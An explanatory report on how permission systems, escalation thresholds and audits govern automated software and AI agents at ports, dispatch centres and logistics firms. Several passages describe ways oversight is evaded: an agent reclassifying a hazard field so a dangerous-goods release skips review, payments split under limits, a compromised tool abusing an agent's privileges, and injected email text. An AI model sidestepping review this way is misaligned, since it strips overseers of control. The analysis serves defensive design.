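# Escalation thresholds and human review of automated actions in ports, emergency response and logistics

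## Automated actions, permissions and human review

Software now runs much of the work at a port's container terminals, where cargo containers pass between ships, trains and trucks. It assigns each container a place in the yard, opens the gate for trucks and records which containers may leave. Emergency dispatch centres and logistics firms rely on software in much the same way. These systems take too many actions for people to examine each one, so operators let most go ahead and send a few to a person for review.

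At an imagined terminal, a ship reports a delay one morning, and the terminal operating system, which plans and records container movements, assigns new yard slots to forty export containers. At noon, a monitoring program finds a refrigerated container set warmer than its booking specifies and sends it a command to change the setting. That afternoon, the terminal operating system matches the last missing document to a container of ammonium nitrate, which can explode, and prepares to lift the hold keeping it on the wharf.

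Only the ammonium nitrate case goes to a person for review. A misplaced container requires an extra crane move, which the managers accept. The temperature command only restores the setting the customer booked, and a later command can reverse it, but can't undo spoilage if nobody notices the problem in time. A truck that has left with the wrong chemical is much harder to recall, so the hold stays on until a duty officer has read the file and approved the release.

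Real ports and shipping lines work similarly. Identec Solutions' *Stacking Strategies and Space Allocation*, a vendor's explainer, describes rule-based software that assigns yard slots and updates them as conditions change. Human procedures are common for dangerous goods. Under the Queensland Government's (2019) port procedures for Cairns, ships report dangerous cargo at least 48 hours before arrival, and a duty officer issues the handling permit.

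The job of correcting wrong settings on refrigerated containers has moved from technicians to automated systems. Riviera's *Maersk Line technology saves millions for reefer cargo owners*, an old trade-press report, says remote monitoring flagged more than 4,500 wrong temperature settings in six months, which technicians then corrected. A later product sheet from Maersk, the Danish shipping line, describes automatic correction of any temperature, humidity or gas setting that differs from the booking, with more than 380,000 containers connected. People still handle changes that depart from the booking, such as when a customer wants a different temperature after the booking is released. For this, Maersk's *Set point change charge implementation* (2023) lists a manual change on the machinery, new documents, a follow-up with whoever has the container and a confirmation, for a $100 charge.

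All three events on the imagined day are automated actions, meaning changes that software makes or triggers in the world or in a record. The yard plan and the temperature command also act on operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, because the plan leads to a crane movement and the command controls a compressor. Lifting the hold changes only a record at first, but its worst possible outcome is the most serious of the three.

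### Permission, threshold and audit

Discussions of oversight for automated systems often confuse three questions: whether the software may take an action, whether a person must review the action first, and whether anyone will review it afterward. The answers can vary independently. An operator can give software broad permissions and audit its actions heavily, or give it narrow permissions and never audit them.

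A program's permission scope is the set of actions it may take and the data and systems it may use. The monitoring program at the imagined terminal may change temperature settings but not holds. Human staff have similar limits. In Port Houston's *Terminal Operating System Users Manual* (2026), an administrator creates roles, attaches privileges to each role and then assigns people to them, and most users cannot edit the definition of a hold. In joint guidance from May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber-security agencies from four other countries recommend giving AI agents only the privileges their task requires. Many operators also divide permissions into tiers.

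Defaults matter here as much as grants. According to IBM's *Hold processing*, the documentation for a logistics program, every transaction can still process a shipment on hold until the operator specifies which ones the hold blocks. The port of Lyttelton in New Zealand works the other way round. In Lyttelton Port Company's *SPARCS N4 User Guide for MPI* (2025), written for biosecurity staff, certain activity with a container triggers an automatic stop as the safe default, and someone then has to decide to release the container. (Confusingly, the guide's word for that stop is "permission", which is nearly the opposite of the sense used here.)

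An escalation threshold is the rule or score above which a permitted action goes to a person instead of going ahead unseen. At the imagined terminal, the rule is that every release of dangerous goods goes to the duty officer. She gives prior approval, meaning human review that must finish before the action takes effect. Port Houston has a simpler version at its gate, where errors on a truck's ticket block the transaction until a clerk fixes them, sends the ticket to a trouble queue or overrides the block. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want designers or operators, never the agent itself, to decide when an action needs approval, and they suggest classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

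A low-impact action is one that the operator's own classification treats as too minor to need review, and that classification can be wrong. If it records both moves only as a "yard-slot change", it will treat moving a container of oxidiser next to a container of fuel the same as moving a container of furniture to another slot, although only the furniture move is minor.

After-the-fact review is human examination of an action that has already taken effect. For example, a supervisor might compare last week's temperature commands with what the customers ordered. If no person examines an action before or after it takes effect, the action is unreviewed, even if the software logs it. If no supervisor at the terminal ever checks the yard moves and the temperature command, both are unreviewed, and the terminal has an audit gap, which is a class of actions whose error rate nobody can work out from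 reviewers' records. Even years of flawless files from the duty officer could leave this gap, because they could contain nothing about yard slots.

A random audit, which picks actions by chance regardless of their risk score, is one way to examine that gap. The terminal could draw fifty yard moves a week and have a planner check them. A seeded error tests the reviewer instead. Someone places a known mistake in the review queue, such as a file with the wrong hazard class, and records whether the duty officer stops it. Both methods help estimate the catch rate, the share of wrong actions that review stops or corrects. This rate depends on which wrong actions are counted. If the software takes or proposes 100 wrong actions in a month, ten of them reach the duty officer and she stops nine, she has caught 90% of the wrong actions she reviewed and 9% of all the wrong actions.

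A single fault can also make many minor actions wrong at once, which is called a common-cause error. For example, if a booking system confuses Fahrenheit with Celsius, the monitoring program will set every refrigerated container on the ship to the wrong temperature, and each command will be too minor for anyone to review. Comparing the containers with their bookings will not reveal the error, because the bookings contain the same wrong temperatures.

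### Why a log entry is not a review

According to Emerson's vendor page, *REFCON Vessel and Terminal Monitoring*, the product logs all data from every refrigerated container and the cargo is "never left unattended". The software monitors the cargo, but that doesn't mean a person does too.

A log entry records that an action happened, but a review needs a person who compares the action with what should have happened and can say that it was wrong. Port Houston's hold records show the dates, the names of the people who applied and released the hold, and the events that the hold blocks while it is active. But the note field is optional on release, so an entry can be complete without giving a reason. At Lyttelton Port Company, a user can highlight many containers from one vessel and release them together. A list of names and times would presumably look the same whether the user had studied every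 container or none.

AI agents make audit logs longer and harder to use. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that long reasoning chains and large amounts of contextual data add to the logs, and that this material is often repetitive or loosely structured. They also describe a hypothetical attacker who takes over a minor tool in a procurement agent's workflow and uses the agent's excessive privileges to approve payments. Because each payment carries the agent's trusted identity, the audit log looks legitimate and the fraud takes longer to find. They advise combining human review with automated log analysis.

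### Rules, scores and agents

The word "software" covers very different machinery, and the differences affect where a threshold can sit.

Rule-based software follows instructions that a person wrote, such as keeping a hold in place if the manifest lists ammonium nitrate and there is no permit on file. The same input gives the same output, and anyone with access can read the rule and challenge it. Single outputs may still be hard to judge. Kalmar's *Container scheduling and decking should be done by the TOS*, a vendor's article that rejects the claim in its title, argues for deciding yard slots, schedules and routes together because each depends on the others. A planner who reviewed one slot on its own would often miss the reason for it.

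A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from past examples. One trained on earlier inspections might give each container a score between 0 and 1 for the chance that the shipper has misdeclared the contents. Someone has to pick the cut-off, perhaps 0.7, above which a container goes to an inspector, and that cut-off is an escalation threshold. Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) observe in *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* that essential services have long used predictive models. The basis for a model's score is harder to inspect than a written rule, but the output is at least a single number of a known kind.

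An AI agent chooses its own steps. The Australian Signals Directorate describes agents as relying on an AI model, such as a large language model (the technology behind chatbots), to interpret a situation, make plans and act through other software, often towards a goal the user has specified only loosely. An agent at the terminal that is asked to clear the day's holds before the trucks arrive might search the manifests, email a freight forwarder, fix a field in a booking and then release a container. It might take different steps if it received the same request the next day.

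An escalation threshold that applies to one action at a time can miss a harmful sequence of actions. Suppose every release of dangerous goods must go to the duty officer. If an agent has already changed a container's hazard class, in what looks like routine data cleaning, so that it no longer counts as dangerous goods, the agent can release it without triggering the rule. Denying the agent write access to hazard fields would help, and so would a threshold on changes to those fields. But somebody has to think of the sequence beforehand, and an agent could carry out many different sequences.

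### What operators automate, and how long a person has

GAO's *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, distinguishes process automation, such as gates that use sensors to identify trucks, from automated equipment that lifts and moves containers. As of June 2023, all ten of the largest US container ports had at least one terminal with process automation, and four had automated equipment. Some of that equipment still needs a remote operator for the last inches of a container's movement. Planning is also partly automated. Port Technology's *Intelligent IT methods as a driver for terminal efficiency*, a vendor's paper, describes algorithms that alert a planner at defined thresholds and take over chosen parts of the plan.

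In emergency response, software sorts incoming calls, proposes which ambulance or fire engine to send and issues public warnings. Much of this software advises a dispatcher, who makes the final decision, but some, such as earthquake alert systems, acts automatically.

Logistics firms automate shipment holds, routing, stock orders and the care of cargo in transit. A single system often handles some problems automatically and escalates others to staff. Maersk's remote monitoring, for example, corrects wrong settings automatically but sends container alarms to depot, terminal or vessel crews. Its power-loss alarms depend on limits set for each commodity.

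The time available for a human check ranges from seconds to days. An earthquake warning depends on detecting the first, weaker waves and reaching people before the strong shaking does. That leaves no time for a person to review the warning, so human judgement has to go into the settings beforehand or into an examination afterwards. A decision to hold cargo leaves hours for review. Port Authority of NSW's *Port Botany dangerous goods* allows certain dangerous cargo to stay on the wharf for 12 hours, with exemptions on application, and Cairns requires 48 hours' notice. Prior approval is feasible in that time, and an operator who skips it does so to save money or labour.

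### How much direct evidence exists

Few studies directly examine AI agents in these three sectors. Even on port automation in general, GAO found too little literature since 2018 to draw broad conclusions about effects, and the data it sought did not exist in usable form. *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Barr, Lesperance and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Homeland Security, discusses agents at length, but mostly as opportunities and technology profiles, and it leaves the applications themselves out of scope.

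In 2024, Crichton and colleagues examined reports on finance, water and energy, but not ports, and found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology. By May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners had written that AI agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure. Their document offers advice but does not measure how well anyone reviews those agents.

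Most of what can be said about unreviewed actions in ports, emergency services and logistics rests on indirect evidence. This includes regulations, results from decision theory and sampling statistics that apply to any software, and experiments on how people check automated advice. Customs services, dispatch centres and freight companies also have records of systems in use, though most of these systems are simpler than agents. Other evidence comes from usage data on agents in other fields and from investigations of failures. How far each type of evidence carries over is a matter of judgement. The limits of human attention probably apply to any system, but catch rates measured on single risk scores may well overstate how often reviewers would find one bad step among an agent's twenty.

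## How permission systems sort actions for review

Software that controls an AI agent's permissions usually runs each proposed action through a series of checks before it takes effect. Most public accounts of these checks are design documents, which describe what the designers intended but not how many wrong actions get through in use. The accounts also come mostly from office software, scientific computing, healthcare and power grids, so a port or dispatch centre would have to adapt the checks.

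### One action, from request to log entry

Suppose an AI agent at the imagined terminal is working through the day's holds and proposes to release the container of ammonium nitrate. The software first has to describe that proposal in a form that rules can match. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, a design from the software company SuperAgentX AI, use four parts: the principal (whoever is acting), the action, the resource and the context. Here those are the agent, the release, the container, and facts such as the time of day and the state of the permit. A policy engine then evaluates the request *q* against the set of policies Π:

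Eval(*q*, Π) = (*d*, Γ)

The output *d* is the decision, and Γ is a list of obligations that come with it, such as getting a person's approval, notifying someone or writing an audit record. An engine can therefore permit an action but require the duty officer to see it first.

The software also checks the agent's identity, typically with a cryptographic key unique to that agent. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computing jobs in which identity links an agent's actions to a user, and a separate authorisation step determines which actions the agent may take on its own. At the terminal, the identity check would confirm that the request came from the holds agent and not from the program that adjusts refrigerated containers, but it can't confirm that the request makes sense.

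The system then checks the action against its rules. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026), deny rules come first and block an action regardless of other factors. Allow rules come second and let low-risk actions through. Anything that matches neither list goes to a person. The terminal might deny agents any change to a hazard class and allow them to release ordinary cargo once its documents match. The action on the ammonium nitrate matches neither rule, so the duty officer reviews it. If the allow rules ran first, a broad one such as "release any container with complete documents" could let through an action that a deny rule was meant to block.

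Huang and Zhou classify actions by reversibility (whether anyone can undo the action) and impact (how much damage it does if it is wrong). Reversibility can change within minutes. If a hold on a container is released, the duty officer can restore it while the container is in the yard, but not after the truck has left. A classifier based only on the type of action, "edit hold status", would label the release reversible in both cases. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, design guidance from Amazon's cloud business, partly addresses this by combining fixed properties of the operation with signals about the request, such as its frequency, its source, the time of day and recent anomalies.

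Designers disagree about whether a language model should classify actions. AWS wants fixed rules to make the final decision, because a model that reads the same untrusted material as the agent could be misled by it. For example, a freight forwarder's email might contain text that makes a release look routine. *Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes agents that browse the web, open files and write code, uses a language model instead. Its prompt instructs the model to require approval for anything irreversible, potentially harmful or impactful, and to lean towards requiring approval when unsure. A model can judge actions that no rule covers, but this one also considers the preceding history, which may include the kind of text that worries AWS. It must answer only yes or no, so an auditor would have no reasons to check.

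When the software flags a release for human approval, it has to pause the action and keep its details. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, the system saves a snapshot of the tool's name, the parameters, the records they refer to and the risk assessment. It then sends a request to the approver and suspends that chain of actions, while the agent continues with other tasks. If the approver agrees, the action resumes from the snapshot, so the container number can't change between approval and release. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026), which describes an assistant for power-grid control rooms, adds a single-use approval token. The operator has to confirm through a separate on-screen prompt, and a typed "yes" in the chat doesn't count.

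A snapshot keeps the request fixed while it awaits review, but conditions can still change. If the duty officer takes three hours to reply, the permit may have lapsed, so the software should check it again before lifting the hold.

The officer also needs enough information to judge the proposed action. AWS lists the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the possible consequences, and warns that review becomes a formality if the reviewer sees only the action itself. How she can respond depends on the product. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research and commercial tools, found that some offer only allow or deny, some let the reviewer edit the action before approving it, and some accept comments. If the product allows editing, the officer could correct the collection time on a release that is otherwise fine.

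If nobody answers a review request, it times out. AWS suggests trying a second reviewer or a manager and then falling back on a safe default, which typically means blocking the operation. Raghav and colleagues have the software either terminate the action or keep it on hold. Both defaults suit decisions about moving ammonium nitrate, which stays where it is. They suit an emergency dispatch centre much less well, because a patient has to wait until someone approves the ambulance. An operator therefore has to choose the default separately for each kind of action.

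Finally, the software writes a log entry. AWS wants it to contain the reviewer's identity, the operation, the decision, any escalation, and the times of the notification and the response. Those two times set an upper limit on how long the reviewer can have spent on the file, which the hold records at Port Houston don't provide. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* describes a log that records every tool the assistant uses and every request the software blocks, as well as the approvals. An auditor could draw a random sample of unreviewed actions from that log, but not from one that held only approvals.

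### Three tiers compared with deny, allow and ask

Many designs assign actions to tiers instead of checking them against lists. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) describes three tiers. The software carries out actions in the lowest tier automatically. For actions in the middle tier, it notifies a person, who has 30 seconds to cancel. For actions in the highest tier, it waits for a person's approval.

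The two designs differ most in how they handle actions that nobody foresaw. Under deny, allow and ask, an unforeseen action matches no rule, so it goes to a person for review. The review queue therefore grows with every new kind of work, and managers can shorten it only by writing more allow rules. In a tiered system, the handling of an unforeseen action depends on the default tier. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) describes four tiers, named auto, spot check, gate and hold, with auto as the default. The component that assigns tiers can raise an action above the default but never lower it, and the tier is then locked so that later steps cannot move the action to a laxer one. However, an action that the component wrongly classifies as harmless stays at auto.

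If the duty officer is on the phone and doesn't respond, an action in the approval tier waits, while an action in the notification tier goes ahead after 30 seconds. If she never reads the notification, the action goes unreviewed, even though the system's designers would count it as overseen. This may be acceptable for a temperature command that a later command can reverse. But for a release to a truck already at the gate, 30 seconds is probably too short for her to open the file.

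Operators can combine the designs by applying deny rules first and then tiers. Some systems also let the user set one level of review for the whole agent. *PegasusAI Studio* has three levels. At "assist" the agent only proposes changes, and at "autopilot" it acts without confirmation. The default level, "approve", lets it change files inside the user's project but requires confirmation for riskier changes elsewhere. At that level, submitting a computing job always needs confirmation, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands. Huang and Zhou describe five settings in Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. These range from prompting for everything dangerous to having no gates, a choice that can bypass even careful classification of actions.

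Systems can also treat the same risk label differently. AWS's baseline sends low-risk changes to one reviewer and lets only read-only operations proceed without review, while Huang and Zhou approve low-risk actions automatically. At a minute per review, a terminal that made 1,000 yard moves a day would need nearly 17 hours of staff time daily to follow the AWS baseline, so it would almost certainly choose automatic approval. Read-only access can also be harmful, since an agent that can read every manifest can reveal which containers hold valuable goods.

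An escalated action does not necessarily reach a human. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), escalation means suspending the action until a higher authority responds, and that authority can be a person, another agent with more rights or an external workflow. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025), a healthcare design, has AI agents review one another's reasoning in layers and brings in a clinician only under set conditions. An operator has to count human decisions to know how many actions people reviewed, because the number of escalations could be much larger.

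### What triggers a review, and what each trigger misses

Fixed limits are the easiest triggers to understand. A rule might send every payment above $5,000 to a manager, or every change of more than two degrees in a refrigerated container to a technician. Staff can read, test and argue about such a rule. But a limit on single actions does not cap their total. An agent that makes forty payments of $4,900 spends $196,000 without review, and five changes of two degrees warm a container by ten. Huang and Zhou recognise that individually safe actions can be dangerous together, and propose nested limits around the agent, including caps on its budget and on how often it can call other software. A daily spending cap would catch the forty payments, but not if they were split evenly among ten agents with separate caps.

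A confidence trigger sends an action to a person when the model's own estimate that it is right falls below a threshold. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reports that Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, supports this directly. The trigger catches a wrong action only if the model's confidence in it is low. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and a model reports higher confidence than that for 9,500 of its 10,000 actions. If 1% of those 9,500 are wrong, 95 wrong actions go ahead without review, because reviewers see only the other 500. Raising the threshold helps only to the extent that wrong actions score lower than right ones, which may not always be the case. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that developers typically train language models to produce answers people rate highly, not to recognise when a question lies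 beyond their knowledge.

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* uses assessed risk as well as low confidence to decide which cases go to a human. When a case is escalated even though the agents report confidence above 0.90, it is mostly because the system has rated the risk as high or critical. Roitman's escalation rule similarly combines confidence with irreversibility and a spending limit. With a risk test, a confident mistake about a dangerous case can still reach a person. If the agents also underestimate the risk, neither test will flag the case for review.

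Anomaly scores measure how far an action departs from the usual pattern. They can flag actions that no rule covers, such as a burst of releases at three in the morning. An error that builds up slowly can become part of the usual pattern before it raises the score. A common-cause error such as the Fahrenheit mix-up can also go undetected, because no container stands out from its neighbours. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an attacker who uses a trusted agent's identity and behaves much as that agent would. Anomaly detection may miss the intruder until some other sign exposes the deception. Anomaly scores can also flag too many actions. On the day of a storm, almost everything at a port is unusual, so the review queue fills with correct actions.

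Novelty triggers send the first action of a kind, such as the first release to a new haulier, to a person and let later ones through. However, a familiar action can become dangerous in new circumstances. AWS discusses a similar mechanism, the persistent trust grant, in which a reviewer approves a pattern once and matching actions then need no further approval. If she approves "releases to this haulier" on a day when it is collecting furniture, the grant also covers its first load of oxidiser. AWS advises tying each grant to a specific command, type of parameter or resource, and excluding or periodically reconfirming the riskier ones. It says nobody should issue a grant for all future operations of a type, because that removes human review from the whole class.

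Some coding agents, including Codex, GitHub Copilot's agent mode and the sandboxed version of Claude Code, use a boundary instead. They act without approval inside a sandbox (a closed-off working area) and stop for approval only when they try to reach outside it. This limits damage to other systems, but it works only if nothing important is inside the sandbox. An agent confined to a port terminal's booking records could change a hazard class without asking for approval, and the consequences would appear later in the yard.

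Combining several triggers helps most when they rely on different information. A spending limit and an anomaly score may catch different mistakes. But a fixed rule for dangerous goods, a risk model and a novelty check could all miss the same container if they all take its hazard class from the same incorrect manifest.

### How a permission scope goes wrong

Every trigger depends on the agent's permission scope being roughly right, and scopes tend to get out of date. A common fault is granting a permission once and never checking it again. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe systems that evaluate an agent's permissions at start-up instead of at each action, so an old "allow" decision stays in force after the reason for it has gone. In one of their hypothetical cases, a customer-support agent relies on stored authorisations after an attacker takes over its scheduling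 component. The agent can then perform sensitive account operations that should require a fresh check every time. At a terminal, the same fault might arise if a manager lets the holds agent edit bookings during a storm backlog and forgets to withdraw the permission when the backlog clears.

Even if nobody forgets anything, an agent may inherit privileges its task doesn't need because it was given the same role as an employee in that job. The agencies' examples are an email assistant that can write to any inbox and a calendar program that can see everyone's meetings. Small tools connected to an agent can inherit its rights in turn. A program that looks up addresses needs almost no access, but if it runs with the agent's credentials, anyone who controls it can do what the agent can do.

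Trust between agents extends the problem. If agent A accepts whatever agent B sends, a fault or an attacker in B affects A, even if A's permissions are narrow. For example, a yard-planning agent with no right to edit hazard classes will still put a container in the wrong place if it accepts a wrong class from a data-cleaning agent.

The agencies' procurement scenario, in which an attacker approves payments through a minor tool, combines all three faults. To reduce friction, the organisation gives its procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and it evaluates those permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and actions. Whoever controls the tool inherits the agent's rights, and can also change contracts through carefully worded requests without triggering an alert. Security specialists call this a "confused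 deputy", meaning a program with high privileges that acts for someone who has no right to the result.

Suppose the organisation had also installed all the checks from the terminal example. The identity check would pass, because the request comes from the procurement agent. No deny rule would apply, since paying suppliers is the agent's job, and an allow rule might well cover it. A payment below the spending limit would go ahead without review. Every log entry would be accurate, but none would show that the instruction began with a compromised tool. An auditor who compared the log with the agent's permissions would find nothing wrong, but might find a problem by comparing the payments with the goods that had arrived.

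The scenario is hypothetical and does not show how often such attacks happen. It does show that approval thresholds control which actions a person reviews, while permission scope limits what an agent can do at all. A lower payment threshold would have sent more of the fraudulent payments to a person, who might still have approved them because the requests came from a trusted agent. Giving the tool its own identity with narrow permissions would have prevented the attacker from starting a payment. Permission scope also matters in another of the agencies' examples, which involves no compromised software. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks an update agent to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow both, which destroys part of the evidence.

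### Alarm management, the older counterpart

Refineries and chemical plants had a version of this sorting problem long before AI agents. Their control systems can attach alarms to thousands of measurements, but an operator can deal with only a few alarms at a time. An operator who receives 300 alarms an hour has an average of twelve seconds for each.

The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 is a well-known example of overload. The official investigation report came out in 1997, and *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, describes what happened. An electrical storm disturbed the plant in the morning, and staff shut down all but one of the Pembroke Cracking Company's units. In the remaining unit, pumps kept pushing flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut,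 although the control system showed it as open. The vessel filled, and the liquid escaped through the pressure-relief system into the flare line, which could not handle it. A pipe failed and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded about five hours after the trouble began. The fires burned until the evening of 26 July.

An excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective, but HSE lists other failures too. The control-panel graphics gave no proper overview of the process, maintenance was inadequate, and the company had modified the plant without assessing the consequences. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

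According to the International Society of Automation (ISA), companies including Texaco, BP, Exxon, Shell and Honeywell formed a consortium in 1994 to improve responses to abnormal situations. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA) issued its guide to alarm systems, Publication 191, in 1999. ISA published its own alarm standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009 and revised it in 2016. An international version, IEC 62682, followed in late 2014, and its second edition came out in December 2022 (IEC, 2022). Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) announced a new edition of the EEMUA guide.

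In this tradition, an alarm signals a condition that needs a timely response from the operator. A message that requires no action belongs on a display or in a log. iTeh Standards' *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2023), a catalogue entry for the European edition, describes the standard as covering alarms shown to operators from control systems, separately packaged equipment and safety systems. The standard itself, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), has a stage called rationalisation, in which engineers justify each alarm, choose its setpoint (the value at which it sounds), assign a priority, document the choice and remove the alarms they reject.

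An alarm's setpoint depends on how long the operator needs to respond. If a tank overflows at 100% full, fills by 2% a minute and takes ten minutes to bring under control, the alarm has to sound at 80% or earlier. Engineers commonly set an alarm's priority by how serious the consequences would be and how much time remains to prevent them. A fuel tank that will overflow in five minutes therefore ranks above a water tank that will overflow in an hour. Agent designs that classify actions only by impact and reversibility leave out time, although a port could easily add it. A pending release for a truck due in ten minutes deserves attention before one for a truck due tomorrow.

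Alarm engineers also consider the total load. IEC's clause on justification includes an alarm's effect on the performance of the alarm system, so a new alarm can fail the test even if it would be useful on its own. Designers of agent permissions could also consider total load, because twenty approval rules that are each sensible may together send the duty officer more files in an hour than she can read. But a shorter queue doesn't solve every problem. The control system at Milford Haven wrongly displayed the valve as open, and cutting the number of alarms would not have corrected that reading.

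## What official rules and guidance require

Legislators, like the managers of the imagined terminal, have to decide which systems need extra attention. They can't regulate every program that moves a container, so they impose extra duties on certain kinds of system and leave the rest to operators. The European Union's AI Act applies these duties to "high-risk" systems, and US federal policy applies them to "high-impact" ones. Incident-reporting laws base their thresholds mainly on the size of the damage. Cyber-security agencies have also published non-binding advice on AI in physical plant and on AI agents, which is more specific than the laws about when a person should approve an action.

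### Advice on AI in operational technology

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate, with agencies from five other countries, published joint principles for using AI in operational technology. The principles are voluntary. They focus on machine-learning models, language models and agents, but owners can also apply them to older rule-based automation.

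The agencies distinguish AI that recommends actions from AI that controls equipment. If a model predicts that a crane motor will fail, engineers can put its recommendation through their existing change-approval process. If a model adjusts the equipment itself, a problem can grow before anyone notices, so the agencies advise limiting active control without a human in the loop. Where AI does change control logic, they want defined points where a person intervenes, based on safety thresholds, alternative sensors or changes in the equipment's state.

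A refrigerated container could have a second thermometer, for example, and alert a technician if the two readings differed by three degrees. This would reveal a faulty sensor but not the Fahrenheit mix-up, because both thermometers would show the temperature set by the software.

The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, partly because the models can produce plausible but false information. They also advise owners to set a performance level below which the plant returns to non-AI control.

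Another recommendation is that logs identify the AI separately from ordinary machines and users. If a yard-planning agent worked under a planner's login, an auditor couldn't tell which moves were the agent's and so couldn't draw a random sample of the agent's moves.

The principles call for human involvement, especially in critical operations, and for logging, regular audits and performance reviews in general. They don't call for human review of minor actions. They also advise that owners know what false positives and false negatives to expect, and how the false positives compare with the rate of true positives. That advice is hard to follow without reviewing some of the actions nobody flagged.

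Suppose a model monitors 1,000 crane motors, of which ten are about to fail. It flags nine of those ten and also 5% of the 990 sound motors, or about 50. Engineers inspect the 59 flagged motors, find nine real faults and soon learn how common false alarms are, but they don't find out about the tenth failing motor until it breaks down or somebody inspects the motors the model didn't flag.

### Advice on AI agents

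The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is stricter about where AI should be used. It says organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, start with clearly defined ones, and extend an agent's access in stages as evaluations justify it. An agent approved for low-risk work must not be able to move into higher-risk work on its own. At the terminal, an agent that tidies booking records could correct a misspelled address, but a barrier would have to stop it from changing a hazard class on its own.

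The same guidance tells organisations to require human approval for high-impact actions such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. This seems inconsistent with its advice to confine agents to low-risk tasks, but the approvals are probably a second safeguard for when agents go beyond those tasks or organisations ignore that advice.

An operator who followed the guidance closely would use agents almost entirely for low-risk work, where the guidance requires the least human review. It suggests approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions and adds a person for high-stakes ones. It doesn't suggest an approval step for low-stakes actions. It also tells reviewers to give priority to high-risk incidents, including cases where a guardrail (an automatic limit on the agent) has fired or a person has refused an action. A low-stakes error that no person or guardrail catches,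 such as assigning the wrong yard slot, would therefore get neither approval beforehand nor priority in review.

The guidance calls for operators to monitor all agent operations, which would include minor ones. It also advises combining human review with automated log analysis, but sets no sample size, frequency or tolerable error rate. A terminal could run an anomaly detector over its agent's log, have a supervisor read only the alerts, and reasonably claim to have followed the advice. The supervisor would then not review any wrong action that looked normal.

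The guidance also does not define "low-risk" by example or number, so two terminals could classify the same action differently while both following it.

### Which systems the AI Act counts as high-risk

The AI Act is binding law, but it applies to port software only if the software is an AI system. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*, that depends on whether the system infers from its input how to generate an output. The European Commission notes in its *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* that not every automated decision-making system qualifies. A fixed rule that keeps a hold on ammonium nitrate until a permit is on file probably doesn't, even if a mistake in it could do serious damage.

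An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a regulated product that needs an independent safety assessment, or a safety component of such a product. Or its use can be listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses. Two entries are most relevant here.

Point 2 covers safety components in certain kinds of infrastructure. *Recital 55*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's explanatory text, lists critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not ports, shipping or warehouses. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, an analysis by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the category "a narrow gateway" because a system has to meet several conditions at once.

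Point 5(d) is broader. *Emergency Dispatch AI Is High-Risk Under the EU AI Act*, a blog post by the vendor RAYVN, quotes it in full. It covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or sets their priority, or sorts emergency patients by urgency. It has no safety-component test, and its wording doesn't depend on whether a dispatcher makes the final decision. Software that marks a call as a duplicate is therefore likely to be covered, even if the dispatch centre regards closing duplicates as clerical work.

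The table applies these provisions to the kinds of software already described, assuming each program is an AI system. All the classifications except the quayside one are inferences from the legal text, not official rulings.

| What the software does | Likely position under the AI Act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts emergency calls or ranks them for an ambulance | High-risk | Point 5(d) names it |
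| Detects heavy objects on a weak quayside | High-risk | The Commission's draft examples treat it as protecting road infrastructure |
| Stops an automated crane from striking a worker | Machinery law applies instead | Legislators moved machinery out of the Act's main regime in 2026 |
| Assigns yard slots | Outside point 2 | Ports are not on the list |
| Releases a hold on dangerous goods | Outside point 2 | Ports are not on the list |
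| Issues an earthquake warning | Probably outside point 5(d) | The warning comes from sensors, not from people's calls |

The fifth row is concerning because neither entry in Annex III would apply if an AI agent lifted the hold on the ammonium nitrate, the one action that the imagined terminal sends to its duty officer. Dangerous-goods law would still govern the cargo, but these two entries would not trigger the AI Act's duties on logs and human oversight.

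The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, treats a quayside system as high-risk because a failure could leave people on a quay wall that is about to collapse, and because the system protects infrastructure connected with road traffic. A port system can therefore be high-risk because of its connection to road traffic, even though its use in a port would not be enough to make it so.

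### How a safety component differs from an efficiency tool

In July 2026 legislators amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) redefines a safety component as one intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

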